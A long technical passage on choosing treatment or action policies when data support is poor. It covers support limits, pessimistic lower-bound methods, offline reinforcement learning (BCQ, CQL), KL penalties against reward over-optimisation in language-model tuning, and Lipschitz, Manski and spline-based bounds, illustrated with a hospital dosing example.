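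Schweisthal and colleagues repeated the experiment with thresholds at other quantiles of the density. Lower thresholds tended to give more consistent results across restarts, and the selected run had low regret in every setting. The experiment's design weakens this check, because a strict threshold can do little damage if the best dose is always the best-supported one. A hospital also couldn't repeat the check on its own records, because the check requires the true outcome of every dose. Schweisthal and colleagues accept that the choice of quantile remains subjective.

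They also limit their recommendation to settings where avoiding harm comes first. In marketing, by contrast, a company might deliberately try actions with little support to reach new customers.

### Later uses of support limits

No independent replication of the dosage study seems to have appeared by October 2026. In their method for headlines, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) set the minimum propensity for types of headline. Any single headline has a propensity close to zero, so a minimum for single headlines would exclude nearly all of them.

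To produce a headline of the chosen type, the original system writes headlines for the article until one fits. If the type has a probability of 0.05, this takes 20 attempts on average, so the minimum propensity also limits the average number of attempts. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the method uses an ordinary headline from the original system. Because the original system writes all the headlines, those of each type are the kind it produced before, and the recorded outcomes for that type still apply. However, the method cannot pick the best headline within a type.

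On a benchmark of personalised film descriptions, the method raised the average simulated reward from 0.103 to 0.236. Two methods that also used data on which prompt had produced each text reached 0.227 and 0.268. The main comparisons vary how the method forms types and learns the policy, but none removes the limit, so the limit's contribution is unclear.

Medical researchers have used the same principle for sequences of decisions. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (2024) trained policies that choose among six categories of heparin dose in intensive care. One of the algorithms, batch-constrained Q-learning, considers only actions that resemble those in the records. Its policy consistently scored better than the others and varied less. Those scores are estimates from past records, and no patient received the doses the policy proposed.

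Strict exclusion is harder to apply when an action is a whole course of treatment. In *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization*, Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus (2026) consider dosing schedules that can change at any moment. Overlap would require the records to contain every possible schedule for every patient history, which they call practically impossible. They agree that unrestricted optimisation exploits a model's errors, but their method adds a penalty to a schedule's predicted cost instead of forbidding poorly supported schedules outright.

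## Penalising poor support instead of forbidding it

A support limit either allows a dose or forbids it, although support is a matter of degree. Suppose a hospital requires ten records for a dose, and individual recovery scores have a standard deviation of 20. The average score then has a standard error of 20/√9 = 6.7 points for a dose with nine records and 6.0 for a dose with eleven. The limit excludes the first dose, however good its results, but treats the second the same as a dose with 400 records and a standard error of 1. The hospital could therefore still choose the second dose because its average was high by chance.

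A graded penalty subtracts more from an estimate when fewer records support it. If the penalty is two standard errors, the estimates for the doses with nine and eleven records fall by 13.3 and 12.1 points, and the estimate for the dose with 400 records falls by 2.

### Judging policies by a lower bound

Pessimism applies such a penalty to whole policies. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, choose the policy with the highest V̂(π) − R(π), where V̂(π) is the policy's estimated value and R(π) is a bound on the error of that estimate. The bound comes from the data and differs from policy to policy. If it holds for every candidate, the chosen policy π̂ and the best policy π* satisfy

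V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*).

The outer inequalities apply the error bound to π̂ and to π*. The middle inequality holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. Regret is therefore at most 2R(π*), twice the penalty of the best policy. The usual guarantee for a plug-in rule depends on the largest error bound among all candidates.

For example, suppose a hospital must choose one dose, A or B, for all its patients. It has records from a trial that randomly assigned 400 patients to A and 4 to B, and the standard errors of the average outcomes are 1 point for A and 10 for B. If the hospital subtracts two standard errors from each average, A loses 2 points and B loses 20, so the hospital picks B only if B's average is more than 18 points higher. The table assumes normally distributed errors.

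| True means | Highest estimate: picks B | Average loss | Highest lower bound: picks B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60, B 55 | 31% | 1.5 | 1% | 0.06 |
| A 60, B 65 | 69% | 1.5 | 10% | 4.5 |

Pessimism nearly eliminates the loss if A is better but triples it if B is better, because four patients are rarely enough to overcome the penalty. The guarantee of 2R(π*) is correspondingly 4 points in the first row and 40 in the second. Jin and colleagues also prove that regret is at most any candidate's regret plus twice that candidate's penalty. For dose A in the second row, this gives a limit of 5 + 4 = 9 points.

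### Weights without an upper limit

It is hard to find a penalty R(π) that bounds the error for every candidate at once. With inverse propensity weighting, one record with a tiny propensity can dominate the average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average by the range of its terms times √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of records and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the smallest propensity is 0.0001, the range is 10,000. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the error bound is then 429, far larger than any possible outcome.

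Empirical Bernstein inequalities depend mainly on the observed variance, but the usual versions add a term proportional to the range divided by the number of records. Here that ratio alone is 10. Capping the weights would limit the range but bias the estimate.

Jin and colleagues prove an inequality of this type that needs no cap. Their penalty is R(π) = β · U(π). Let eᵢ be the propensity of the action that π would choose for patient i. Then U(π) is the largest of three quantities:

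- (1/n) · √( Σᵢ 1[tᵢ = π(xᵢ)] / eᵢ² )
- (1/n) · √( Σᵢ 1/eᵢ )
- (1/n) · ( Σᵢ 1/eᵢ³ )^(1/4)

The top quantity measures noise in the records that match the policy. The middle quantity includes every patient, matched or not. The bottom quantity allows for chance variation in the top one and is usually smaller than the middle one.

The middle quantity is essential when matches are missing. Suppose each patient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving the action the policy would choose. A set of 1,000 records then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no match. When there is no match, the top quantity is zero, as if the estimate were exact, but the middle one is (1/1,000) · √(1,000 × 1,000) = 1, the full width of the outcome scale.

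The factor β grows with the complexity of the set of candidate policies, because a richer set offers more chances of a large error. With high probability, regret is then at most 2βU(π*). If every action of the best policy has a propensity of at least C, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(Cn), apart from logarithmic factors. It doesn't depend on the propensities of other actions, whereas earlier guarantees for plug-in rules used the smallest propensity of any action. If the best policy's propensities are 0.5 and some other action's is 0.001, the older guarantees need about 500 times as many records for the same limit. Jin and colleagues also show that no method can achieve a better rate across all problems with the same C.

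One can infer little from a rate about the regret in a particular study, however. For two doses and policies of the form "high dose up to some age", with 1,000 records and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires β to be at least 53. Even if every propensity is 0.5, the limit on regret is 4.7, although regret can't exceed 1. The limit drops below 1 only at about 28,000 records. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues used values of β between 0.1 and 15, which the theorem doesn't cover, and proposed choosing β by cross-validation.

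In Jin and colleagues' simulations with ten actions, the penalised rule beat the plug-in rule when the logging policy favoured the best actions. When the logging policy alternated between the better and the worse half of the actions, a small penalty helped but a large one could do harm. When the best actions were rare in the records, both rules did badly. Jin and colleagues also converted 33 classification data sets into decision problems. The penalised rule did better than the plug-in rule on many of them, but the two were about equal where all actions remained fairly common.

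When a trial randomises everyone, the penalty may change almost nothing. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) analyses an experiment on sobriety incentives with 222 rickshaw drivers, three treatments and 81 candidate policies. The outcome was the share of days worked. The estimated value was 0.904 for the policy with the highest estimate, 0.903 for the policy chosen by a lower bound, and 0.891 for the control policy.

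### Known propensities

Jin and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the propensities, as in a randomised trial or the logs of a recommender system. Their result also covers software that learns as it runs and gradually stops choosing actions that look poor. But a hospital must estimate how its doctors choose doses, and they leave that case open. Rare actions have few records from which to estimate their propensities, and the weights are very sensitive to errors in small propensities. Estimating a propensity of 0.01 as 0.02 halves the patient's weight and makes the penalty too small.

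The review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a theorem by Athey and Wager that allows estimated propensities but requires bounded weights, which amounts to strong overlap. Neither theorem covers a hospital whose doctors follow no written rule and rarely give some doses.

Pessimistic methods can also use outcome models instead of weights. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) keeps every model in a given class that fits the data acceptably, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. This avoids dividing by small propensities, but it relies on the class containing a good model. If the class contained only quadratics, every acceptable fit to the three low-dose readings would probably overestimate the outcome at the maximum dose.

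The method of Jin and colleagues also cannot estimate the value of an action that nobody took. It sets a policy's estimated value to minus infinity if, for any recorded patient, the policy would choose an action with zero propensity. In the original hospital, where no patient over 80 had the high dose, it therefore rejects "high dose for everyone", as a support limit would. Comparing that policy with others requires an assumption about how patients over 80 would respond to the high dose.

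### Errors that feed on themselves

Poor support does more damage when decisions come in sequences, as when a doctor adjusts a dose every day. Offline reinforcement learning derives policies for such problems from past records. It trains a value model Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The records don't contain this total for a new policy, so the model learns from its own prediction for the next step:

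Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next recorded state, and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The records contain s, a, r and s′, but a′ may never occur in them.

Suppose a stable patient stays in the same state, each day on the recorded dose brings a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99. The true value of staying on that dose is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose the model always predicts 5 per cent more for an untried dose. The policy plans to switch to the untried dose tomorrow, so the update for today's recorded dose is

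Q ← 1 + 0.99 × 1.05 × Q = 1 + 1.0395 Q.

Because 1.0395 is greater than 1, the prediction grows without limit. Starting from zero, it reaches about 1,200 after 100 updates and 59,000 after 200. For a single decision, the error would have stayed at 5 per cent. A learner that could act on its prediction would try the dose and discover the mistake, but an offline learner cannot try it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a standard algorithm on three fixed data sets, each from a different source:

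- an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions
- an agent that was still learning
- a trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. In the second case, both agents used the same algorithm and learned from identical records, but only one chose the actions. The expert's data didn't help because they contained few examples of actions the expert didn't favour, so nothing corrected the model when it overrated them.

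### Constraining actions or lowering their values

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the method that later researchers applied to heparin doses. BCQ restricts which actions can enter the update. A generative model learns which actions the records contain for each state and proposes several candidates. A second network can adjust each candidate by a limited amount, and the policy takes the one with the highest predicted value. BCQ imitates the records if it uses one candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates and the size of the allowed adjustments increase.

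Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states that change without randomness, a simplified version of BCQ does at least as well as the logging policy from any recorded state, provided that the records contain complete sequences. In their experiments, BCQ matched or beat the logging policy in every task, and plain imitation did better than BCQ only on the expert's data. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms scored below the logging policy, and that a version of BCQ for discrete actions outperformed those algorithms.

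*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lets the policy consider any action but lowers the predicted values of poorly supported ones. It adds a term to the training loss equal to the average predicted value of the policy's actions minus that of the recorded actions, multiplied by α. Training therefore pushes predictions down for the policy's actions and up for the recorded ones.

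For a single decision with a separate value for each action, minimising this loss gives

Q(a) = r̄(a) − α · [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1],

where r̄(a) is the mean recorded reward, π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing a, and π₀(a) is the logging policy's. A policy that always takes an action with a propensity of 0.5 loses α, and one that always takes an action with a propensity of 0.01 loses 99α. Averaged over the policy's actions, the loss is

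α · Σₐ π(a) · [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1].

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the sum is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from the logging policy. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL for sequences maximises the estimated return minus a penalty of this form.

The CQL penalty is much steeper than the one Jin and colleagues use. Lowering a policy's propensities from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies theirs by about 7 and CQL's by 99. As records accumulate, CQL's penalty also stays the same unless the analyst reduces α. The theory shows that a smaller α is enough with more data. But CQL doesn't require known propensities.

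Kumar and colleagues compared predicted returns with actual returns on three data sets for the one-legged robot. A common safeguard, training several value models and using the lowest prediction, overestimated returns by 3.7 million to 26 trillion with two models and by 2,470 to 885,000 with twenty. CQL underestimated returns by 7 to 43.

CQL also scored well on D4RL, a set of benchmark tasks with fixed data. In two medium-sized mazes, where a simulated robot had to combine parts of recorded routes, it scored 61 and 54. The earlier methods scored 0, apart from one score of 8. But on one task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, plain imitation scored 57 and the two versions of CQL scored 39 and 40.

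### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The D4RL benchmark is now too easy to distinguish the best methods from one another. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes it as saturated since 2024, and *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) makes it harder by using only 10,000 recorded steps per task. Many researchers have moved to *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has 85 data sets for simulated movement, manipulation and drawing tasks.

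Recent methods often penalise the policy instead of the value model. ReBRAC can penalise both for departing from recorded actions. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) tuned ReBRAC for comparison and set the policy's penalty first because it generally matters far more than the value model's. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) drops the penalty on the value model. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead avoids evaluating unseen actions during training.

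*Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method averaged 68 on six OGBench tasks, compared with 63 for the rival method SORL-8 and 47 for flow Q-learning, which trains its policy partly to copy a model of the recorded behaviour. On two D4RL pen tasks, the new method scored 82 and 75, while the best rival on each scored 77 and 80. These differences were smaller than the reported uncertainty of 7 to 11 points.

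The older methods BCQ and CQL appear less often in the newest comparisons. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the best or joint best results on OGBench and the D4RL mazes in a comparison that includes imitation, IQL, ReBRAC and flow Q-learning, but neither BCQ nor CQL. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) still includes both, and *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses CQL as its main baseline on D4RL.

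Such rankings don't isolate the effect of a penalty, because the methods also differ in their networks and training. Published scores also partly reflect the amount of tuning. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many researchers choose settings by running trained policies in the target environment, often without reporting how many trials they used. Jackson and colleagues propose fixing the range of settings in advance and reporting performance for each number of trial runs. A hospital can't readily try out a range of penalties on its patients, so benchmark scores obtained with extensive trials probably overstate what it could achieve from records alone.

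### Language models and learned rewards

Developers of language models use a similar penalty when they tune a model with human feedback. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then tune the language model to give answers with high predicted rewards. If the comparisons mostly involve typical answers from an earlier version, called the reference model, the reward model has to extrapolate to unusual answers. The tuning therefore maximises

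E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where r̂(x, y) is the predicted reward for answer y to prompt x. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the tuned model's answers. The penalty acts as a soft support limit. It rules out answers that the reference model would never give, and it allows rare ones only if their predicted rewards are high enough.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provided early measurements of how well this works. In the experiments, a "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, so the researchers could compare predicted rewards with the gold standard. As the language model moved away from the reference model, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed

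R(d) = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak.

In that experiment, adding the KL penalty raised the predicted reward at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty could still stop the model from moving too far.

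Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. The same formula fitted these models' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the study didn't measure human preferences directly. Correcting for answer length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

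One weakness of the KL penalty is that it grows only logarithmically as answers become rarer. The penalty for always giving an answer with a reference probability of 0.01 is 4.6β, and lowering that probability to 0.0001 only doubles it, to 9.2β. With a chi-squared penalty like CQL's, the values are 99β and 9,999β.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives the bad one 0.1 per cent of the time. If the reward model mistakenly scores the bad answer 10 points above the good one, tuning with a KL penalty and β = 1 raises the bad answer's probability to 96 per cent, while a chi-squared penalty with the same β raises it to only 0.6 per cent.

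A KL penalty could achieve the same with β = 5.6, but it would then also limit well-supported improvements. Suppose that on another prompt the better answer has a reference probability of 0.3 and a reward advantage of 1 point. Its probability rises to 0.34 under the stronger KL penalty and to 0.40 under the chi-squared penalty.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a regret bound for a method with a chi-squared penalty. The leading terms are

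2ε√C + 2βC + 4ε²/β,

where ε is the statistical error in learning from the comparisons. C measures coverage and is roughly the average ratio of a good comparison policy's probabilities to the reference model's. Choosing β = ε√(2/C) makes the sum about 7.7ε√C. As in the result of Jin and colleagues, these terms depend on how well the data cover the good policy, whatever policy the method ends up choosing.

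A stronger penalty doesn't correct a reward model that is wrong about common answers. The best strength for the penalty depends on ε, which should fall as developers collect more comparisons. It is less clear how quickly over-optimisation decreases with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

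## Filling the gap with a stated assumption

Some questions concern a whole population, including people for whom data are sparse. *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap* (Nethery, Mealli and Dominici, 2019) examines whether natural gas compressor stations raise cancer mortality, using data on 978 counties in the American Midwest. Among some kinds of county, almost all or almost none had a station. Trimming would remove these counties, but regulators want to know the burden of disease for the whole population. Nethery and colleagues argue that researchers in this position may prefer to keep the original question and add a modest assumption.

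Any answer for unsupported cases needs an assumption. In a plug-in policy, that assumption is implicit in the form of the outcome model. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, replace it with a weaker, explicit assumption that readers can dispute, which is that the mean outcome doesn't change too quickly from one kind of case to the next. They do this because trying every action on every kind of case, which would guarantee overlap, may be unethical or too expensive in high-stakes settings.

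### Bounds from two neighbours

For a given action t, the mean outcome μ is L-Lipschitz if it changes by at most L per unit of distance between covariates:

|μ(t, x) − μ(t, x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

The assumption concerns means, because two individual patients of the same age can have very different scores.

Suppose patients aged 80 average 70 points on the high dose, and another hospital reports an average of 60 for patients aged 88. A doctor wants to know the mean at age 83 and assumes that it changes by at most 2.5 points per year of age. Each neighbour then gives a range:

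- age 80, three years away: 70 ± 7.5, or 62.5 to 77.5
- age 88, five years away: 60 ± 12.5, or 47.5 to 72.5

The mean must lie in both ranges, so it is between 62.5 and 72.5. If L were 1.25, the two ranges would meet at a single value, 66.25, which lies on the straight line between the averages. Any smaller L would contradict the records.

With many supported cases xⱼ, the bounds at x are the tightest that any of them provides:

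lower(x) = maxⱼ [ μ̂(t, xⱼ) − L · d(x, xⱼ) ]

upper(x) = minⱼ [ μ̂(t, xⱼ) + L · d(x, xⱼ) ].

Beyond the edge of the data, a case has neighbours on one side only. In the original hospital, if the high dose has a mean of 70 at every age up to 80, then with L = 2.5 the mean could be anywhere from 57.5 to 82.5 at age 85 and from 45 to 95 at age 90.

### Bounds on a policy's value

Khan and colleagues split a policy's value into a supported part, which they estimate by inverse propensity weighting, and an unsupported part, which they bound. Suppose the hospital's patients over 80 are aged 82, 86 and 90 in equal numbers. With L = 2.5, the lower bounds on their mean scores average 55 and the upper bounds average 85. Giving everyone the high dose therefore has a value between 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 67 and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 85 = 73. If the hospital assumed only that scores lie between 0 and 100, the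 range would be 56 to 76. Such ranges are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

To find the bounds in general, Khan and colleagues set up a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. For one action, let mᵢ be the unknown mean outcome for case i, and wᵢ the probability that the policy takes the action in that case. The program minimises

(1/n) Σ wᵢ mᵢ, summed over the unsupported cases,

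subject to |mᵢ − mⱼ| ≤ L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair of cases, and mᵢ = μ̂(xᵢ) for every supported case. Maximising the same sum gives the upper bound.

The solution is the average of the individual lower bounds given above, because unsupported cases never tighten one another's bounds. With age as the only covariate, a bound extended from 80 to 86 and then to 90 is the same as one extended directly from 80 to 90. With several covariates, the distance through another unsupported case is at least as long as the direct distance, so the resulting bound can't be tighter. Computing the average takes time that grows with the square of n, while a general solver's time could grow with the fifth power, since there is a constraint for every pair of cases.

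Khan and colleagues prove that these bounds become sharp as the data grow, meaning the assumption doesn't imply any narrower range. The estimated bounds converge slowly when there are many covariates. With d covariates, the mean squared error of the estimated bound shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), and no method can do much better. With eight covariates, a thousand times as many records would only halve the typical error.

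The method still needs an outcome model that is accurate in the supported region. The model's predictions there must also change no faster than L allows, or the program has no solution. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend smooth models over trees, whose predictions jump.

### Experiments with yeast data and news articles

To test the bounds, Khan and colleagues turned a public data set on yeast into a decision problem. Each of its 1,299 records has eight covariates between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of four classes. An action is a guess at the class, with a reward of 1 if correct. The policy under evaluation drew its guesses from the probabilities of a logistic regression. The logging policy did the same but never guessed a class with a probability below 0.05. The table shows how often the bounds contained the evaluated policy's true value, with a tolerance of 0.01.

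| Assumed L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| no limit (Manski bounds) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Coverage for L = 2 collapses at 10,000 records because by then the fitted model is usually steeper than 2, so the program has no solution. The assumption is false, and the larger sample made this detectable. Most of the other misses come from sampling error. The Manski bounds assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is true here, but they missed the true value a quarter of the time with 1,000 records because they make no allowance for noise. Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for the bounds to future work.

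The good coverage at L = 5 is weak evidence for smoothness. That limit allows the reward to differ by 1 between two cases that are 0.2 apart in a single covariate, which is no restriction because the reward can't vary by more than 1 anyway.

The second experiment used an hour of logs from Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site showed each visitor a randomly chosen article. Khan and colleagues kept only part of the data to simulate a more selective logging policy. The simulated policy showed a random article to visitors who scored above 0.5 on one covariate, and only promising articles to everyone else. They used the remaining records to estimate the click rate for lower cut-offs.

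With a cut-off of 0.3, 10.8 per cent of cases lacked support. The full random data showed that the outcome model alone overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the bounds were 79 per cent narrower than the Manski bounds. Since a visitor either clicks or doesn't, the Manski range is at most 10.8 percentage points wide, and the narrower range at most 2.3 points. A range of 2.3 points is still wide for a policy whose click rate is only a few per cent.

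### Choosing a policy by its worst case

A decision rule can compare actions by their lower bounds. Suppose the hospital allows for a change of up to 5 points per year. The lower bounds for the high dose are then 60 at age 82, 40 at 86 and 20 at 90. If the low dose averages 50 at all three ages, the rule selects the high dose at 82 and the low dose at 86 and 90. If the assumption holds, the policy's value is at least 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × (60 + 50 + 50)/3 = 66.7, compared with 66 for the best policy within the records. Unlike a penalty for sampling noise, the allowance for change doesn't shrink as the same doctors add more records.

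The worst-case rule can choose an unsupported action here because it applies what is known about the high dose in younger patients to older ones. Assuming smoothness across doses would not lead it to choose an untried dose. The lower bound for an untried dose is always the mean for some tried dose minus an allowance for distance, so that tried dose has the better worst case.

In the dose-response example, the steepest rise between the three readings, all at doses up to 0.4, was 2.16 per unit of dose. If L is set to this value, the outcome at dose 1 lies between −0.65 and 1.94. These bounds contain the true value of 0 and rule out the quadratic's prediction of 3.24. But the worst-case rule still picks dose 0.4, as a support limit would.

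Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, applies worst-case choice to algorithmic advice, such as a risk label that a caseworker sees before making a decision. The label is a fixed function of the covariates, so the records never show how caseworkers treat a "low-risk" person who carries a "high-risk" label. But caseworkers don't always follow the label, so people of every kind appear both with and without treatment. If the label affects outcomes only through treatment, the unknown quantity is q, the probability of treatment after a recommendation that such people never received. Their mean outcome would be

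μ₀ + qτ,

where μ₀ is the mean without treatment and τ is the treatment's effect. Smoothness or other assumptions limit q to a range m ± ρ. The worst case is then

μ₀ + mτ − ρ|τ|.

For example, suppose treatment adds 10 points and between 50 and 90 per cent of people would be treated after a recommendation. The midpoint m is 0.7 and the half-width ρ is 0.2, so the gain from recommending treatment is at least 7 − 2 = 5 points. If 30 per cent are treated without a recommendation, the gain is 3 points, so the worst-case rule recommends treatment. If the lower limit were 20 per cent instead of 50, the gain from recommending could be as low as 2 points, and the rule would not recommend treatment.

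Zhou points out that bounding only the response to advice is less conservative than bounding the outcome itself. However, it requires more assumptions. The recorded covariates must account for who gets treated, and caseworkers must respond to new advice as they did to old advice. Zhou therefore considers the method most suitable for small changes to an existing system.

### Estimating L from the supported region

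All these bounds require a value for L. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, use the supported region as a guide. They fit an outcome model there and calculate the slope between each pair of cases:

|μ̂(xᵢ) − μ̂(xⱼ)| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

For each case, they take a high quantile of its slopes, such as the 95th percentile, rather than the steepest slope, which noise can exaggerate. L is the largest of these values over all cases, treated or untreated. However, this L may be smaller than some slopes in the fitted model, in which case the linear program of Khan and colleagues would have no solution.

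To estimate a treatment's average effect, Ma and colleagues split the effect into two parts at a propensity threshold. They use a standard confidence interval for the supported part, and for the unsupported part they construct one that is valid for every L-Lipschitz outcome function. This second interval allows for noise and the largest possible bias, and it doesn't rely on a fitted outcome model once L has been chosen. Adding the corresponding ends of the two intervals, each at 97.5%, gives a 95% interval for the whole effect.

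They first tried this in a simulation with one covariate, where the 80th percentile of the slopes gave an L of about 5 and the 95th gave an L of about 14. The intervals widened as L grew, and at L = 14 they reliably contained the effect in the unsupported region. The usual trimmed estimate often missed the average effect for the full population once the unsupported region grew.

For a more realistic test, they took 539 people from a randomised experiment on bonuses for unemployed people who found work. They created a gap by giving the people with the most extreme estimated effects a treatment probability between 0.5 and 3 per cent. With L at the 95th percentile, 0.32, the interval for the unsupported part contained the true effect in all 100 runs at every gap size. An interval meant to contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time is wider than necessary if it never misses it, which is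 normal for a worst-case method.

The same calculation can guide the collection of new data. In another simulation, Ma and colleagues lacked data in the middle of a covariate's range and at its ends, and could fill in either the middle or the ends. Filling in the middle left a worst-case interval more than four times as wide as filling in the ends did (0.096 against 0.021 with L = 4.28). The middle needed new data less because existing records on both sides already limited the possible values there, as the averages at 80 and 88 did for the patient aged 83.

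### Smoothness where there are no data

An outcome that changes slowly in the supported region may change quickly outside it. In the hospital, the mean score on the high dose is 70 at every age up to 80. With enough records, every estimated slope would be close to zero, and an L based on those slopes would put the mean near 70 at every later age too. Suppose the drug damages old kidneys, so the mean falls by 20 points per year after age 80, reaching 30 at age 82. The worst-case rule with L = 5 would still give the high dose to patients aged 82, because it would calculate a minimum mean of 60, and they would score 20 points lower on average than on the low dose.

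The dose-response curve also becomes steeper outside the data. Its slope never exceeds 2.25 up to dose 0.4 but reaches −6.75 at dose 1. The bounds at dose 1 held anyway, because the curve rises beyond 0.4 before it falls. In practice, steep changes may be most likely in the gaps. For example, doctors may stop prescribing a dose at age 80 because they expect patients to start reacting differently at about that age.

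Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the steepest slope in the supported region is only a lower bound on L, and that choosing a larger value takes subjective judgement about the problem. They advise analysts to decide what a policy must achieve, find the largest L at which the bounds still guarantee it, and ask whether that much smoothness is plausible, rather than commit to one value in advance. In the Yahoo data, for example, the policy with a cut-off of 0.3 has a click rate of at least 4.5 per cent as long as L is at most 0.5. Ma and colleagues similarly raise L until the conclusion changes.

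In the hospital, patients over 80 are on average six years beyond the supported ages, so their lower bounds average 70 − 6L. Giving everyone the high dose is sure to beat giving the low dose after 80 if that average exceeds 50, which requires L to be below 3.3 points per year. The records can't show whether scores could fall faster than that, but a kidney specialist may be able to say.

It is harder to judge whether a value of L is reasonable when there are many covariates, because the value depends on how the distance combines variables measured in different units, such as age and blood pressure. Few experts could say whether 0.32 is a reasonable limit for the 60 covariates in the unemployment data. Khan and colleagues also warn that cases with many covariates tend to be far apart, which makes the bounds loose.

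Sometimes another assumption is easier to defend than smoothness. If doctors are confident that scores on the high dose never improve with age, then 70 is an upper bound for everyone over 80. Khan and colleagues show that their framework can use this kind of assumption instead.

### Trees inside the data, a spline outside

A stronger assumption is that a trend in the supported region continues beyond it. This gives one estimate with an interval around it, instead of a range of equally possible values.

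Nethery and colleagues combine two models, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) and a natural cubic spline. BART adds up many small trees and gives a range of plausible predictions. It fits complicated patterns well but, like a single tree, can't continue a trend beyond the data. They therefore use it only in the supported region, to predict each person's missing outcome and estimate the effect of exposure on that person. They then fit the spline to these estimated effects, mainly as a function of the propensity score, and extend it into the gap. The spline's second predictor is each person's recorded outcome, which is also available for people in the gap.

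They also widen the intervals. If a person's propensity score is a distance d from the nearest supported score, the variance of the predicted effect increases by

10 · d · r,

where r is the range of effects in the supported region. For example, if effects there range over 4 points and d = 0.2, the added variance is 8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The data can't determine how large this addition should be. Nethery and colleagues recommend it because it gave acceptable intervals in simulations. It also depends on the unit of measurement, because it adds a range to a variance. If the same effects were recorded in tenths of a point, the added standard deviation would be only 0.9 points.

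In their main simulations, each data set had 500 people and two covariates, and few or no unexposed people had high propensity scores. The table shows the bias of the estimated average effect in the population and the coverage of its 95% intervals. Each row is based on 1,000 data sets.

| Propensity score | Size of gap | BART: bias | BART: coverage | BART with spline: bias | BART with spline: coverage |
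|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | small | 0.03 | 99% | 0.01 | 100% |
| Correct | medium | 0.05 | 89% | 0.02 | 100% |
| Correct | large | 0.08 | 71% | 0.03 | 100% |
| Wrong model | small | 0.13 | 12% | 0.11 | 62% |
| Wrong model | medium | 0.18 | 4% | 0.15 | 55% |
| Wrong model | large | 0.24 | 1% | 0.21 | 35% |

Adding the spline reduced the bias in every row, but the wider intervals gave adequate coverage only when the propensity scores were correct. The two halves of the table also use different outcome formulas, so the wrong propensity model may not be the only reason for the poor coverage. In the lower half, the effect depends on the square of a covariate, which a straight tail can't follow indefinitely.

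Gutman and Rubin's older method, which also uses splines, did worse than both. Its bias ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, and its coverage never exceeded 33 per cent.

### Gaussian-process tails

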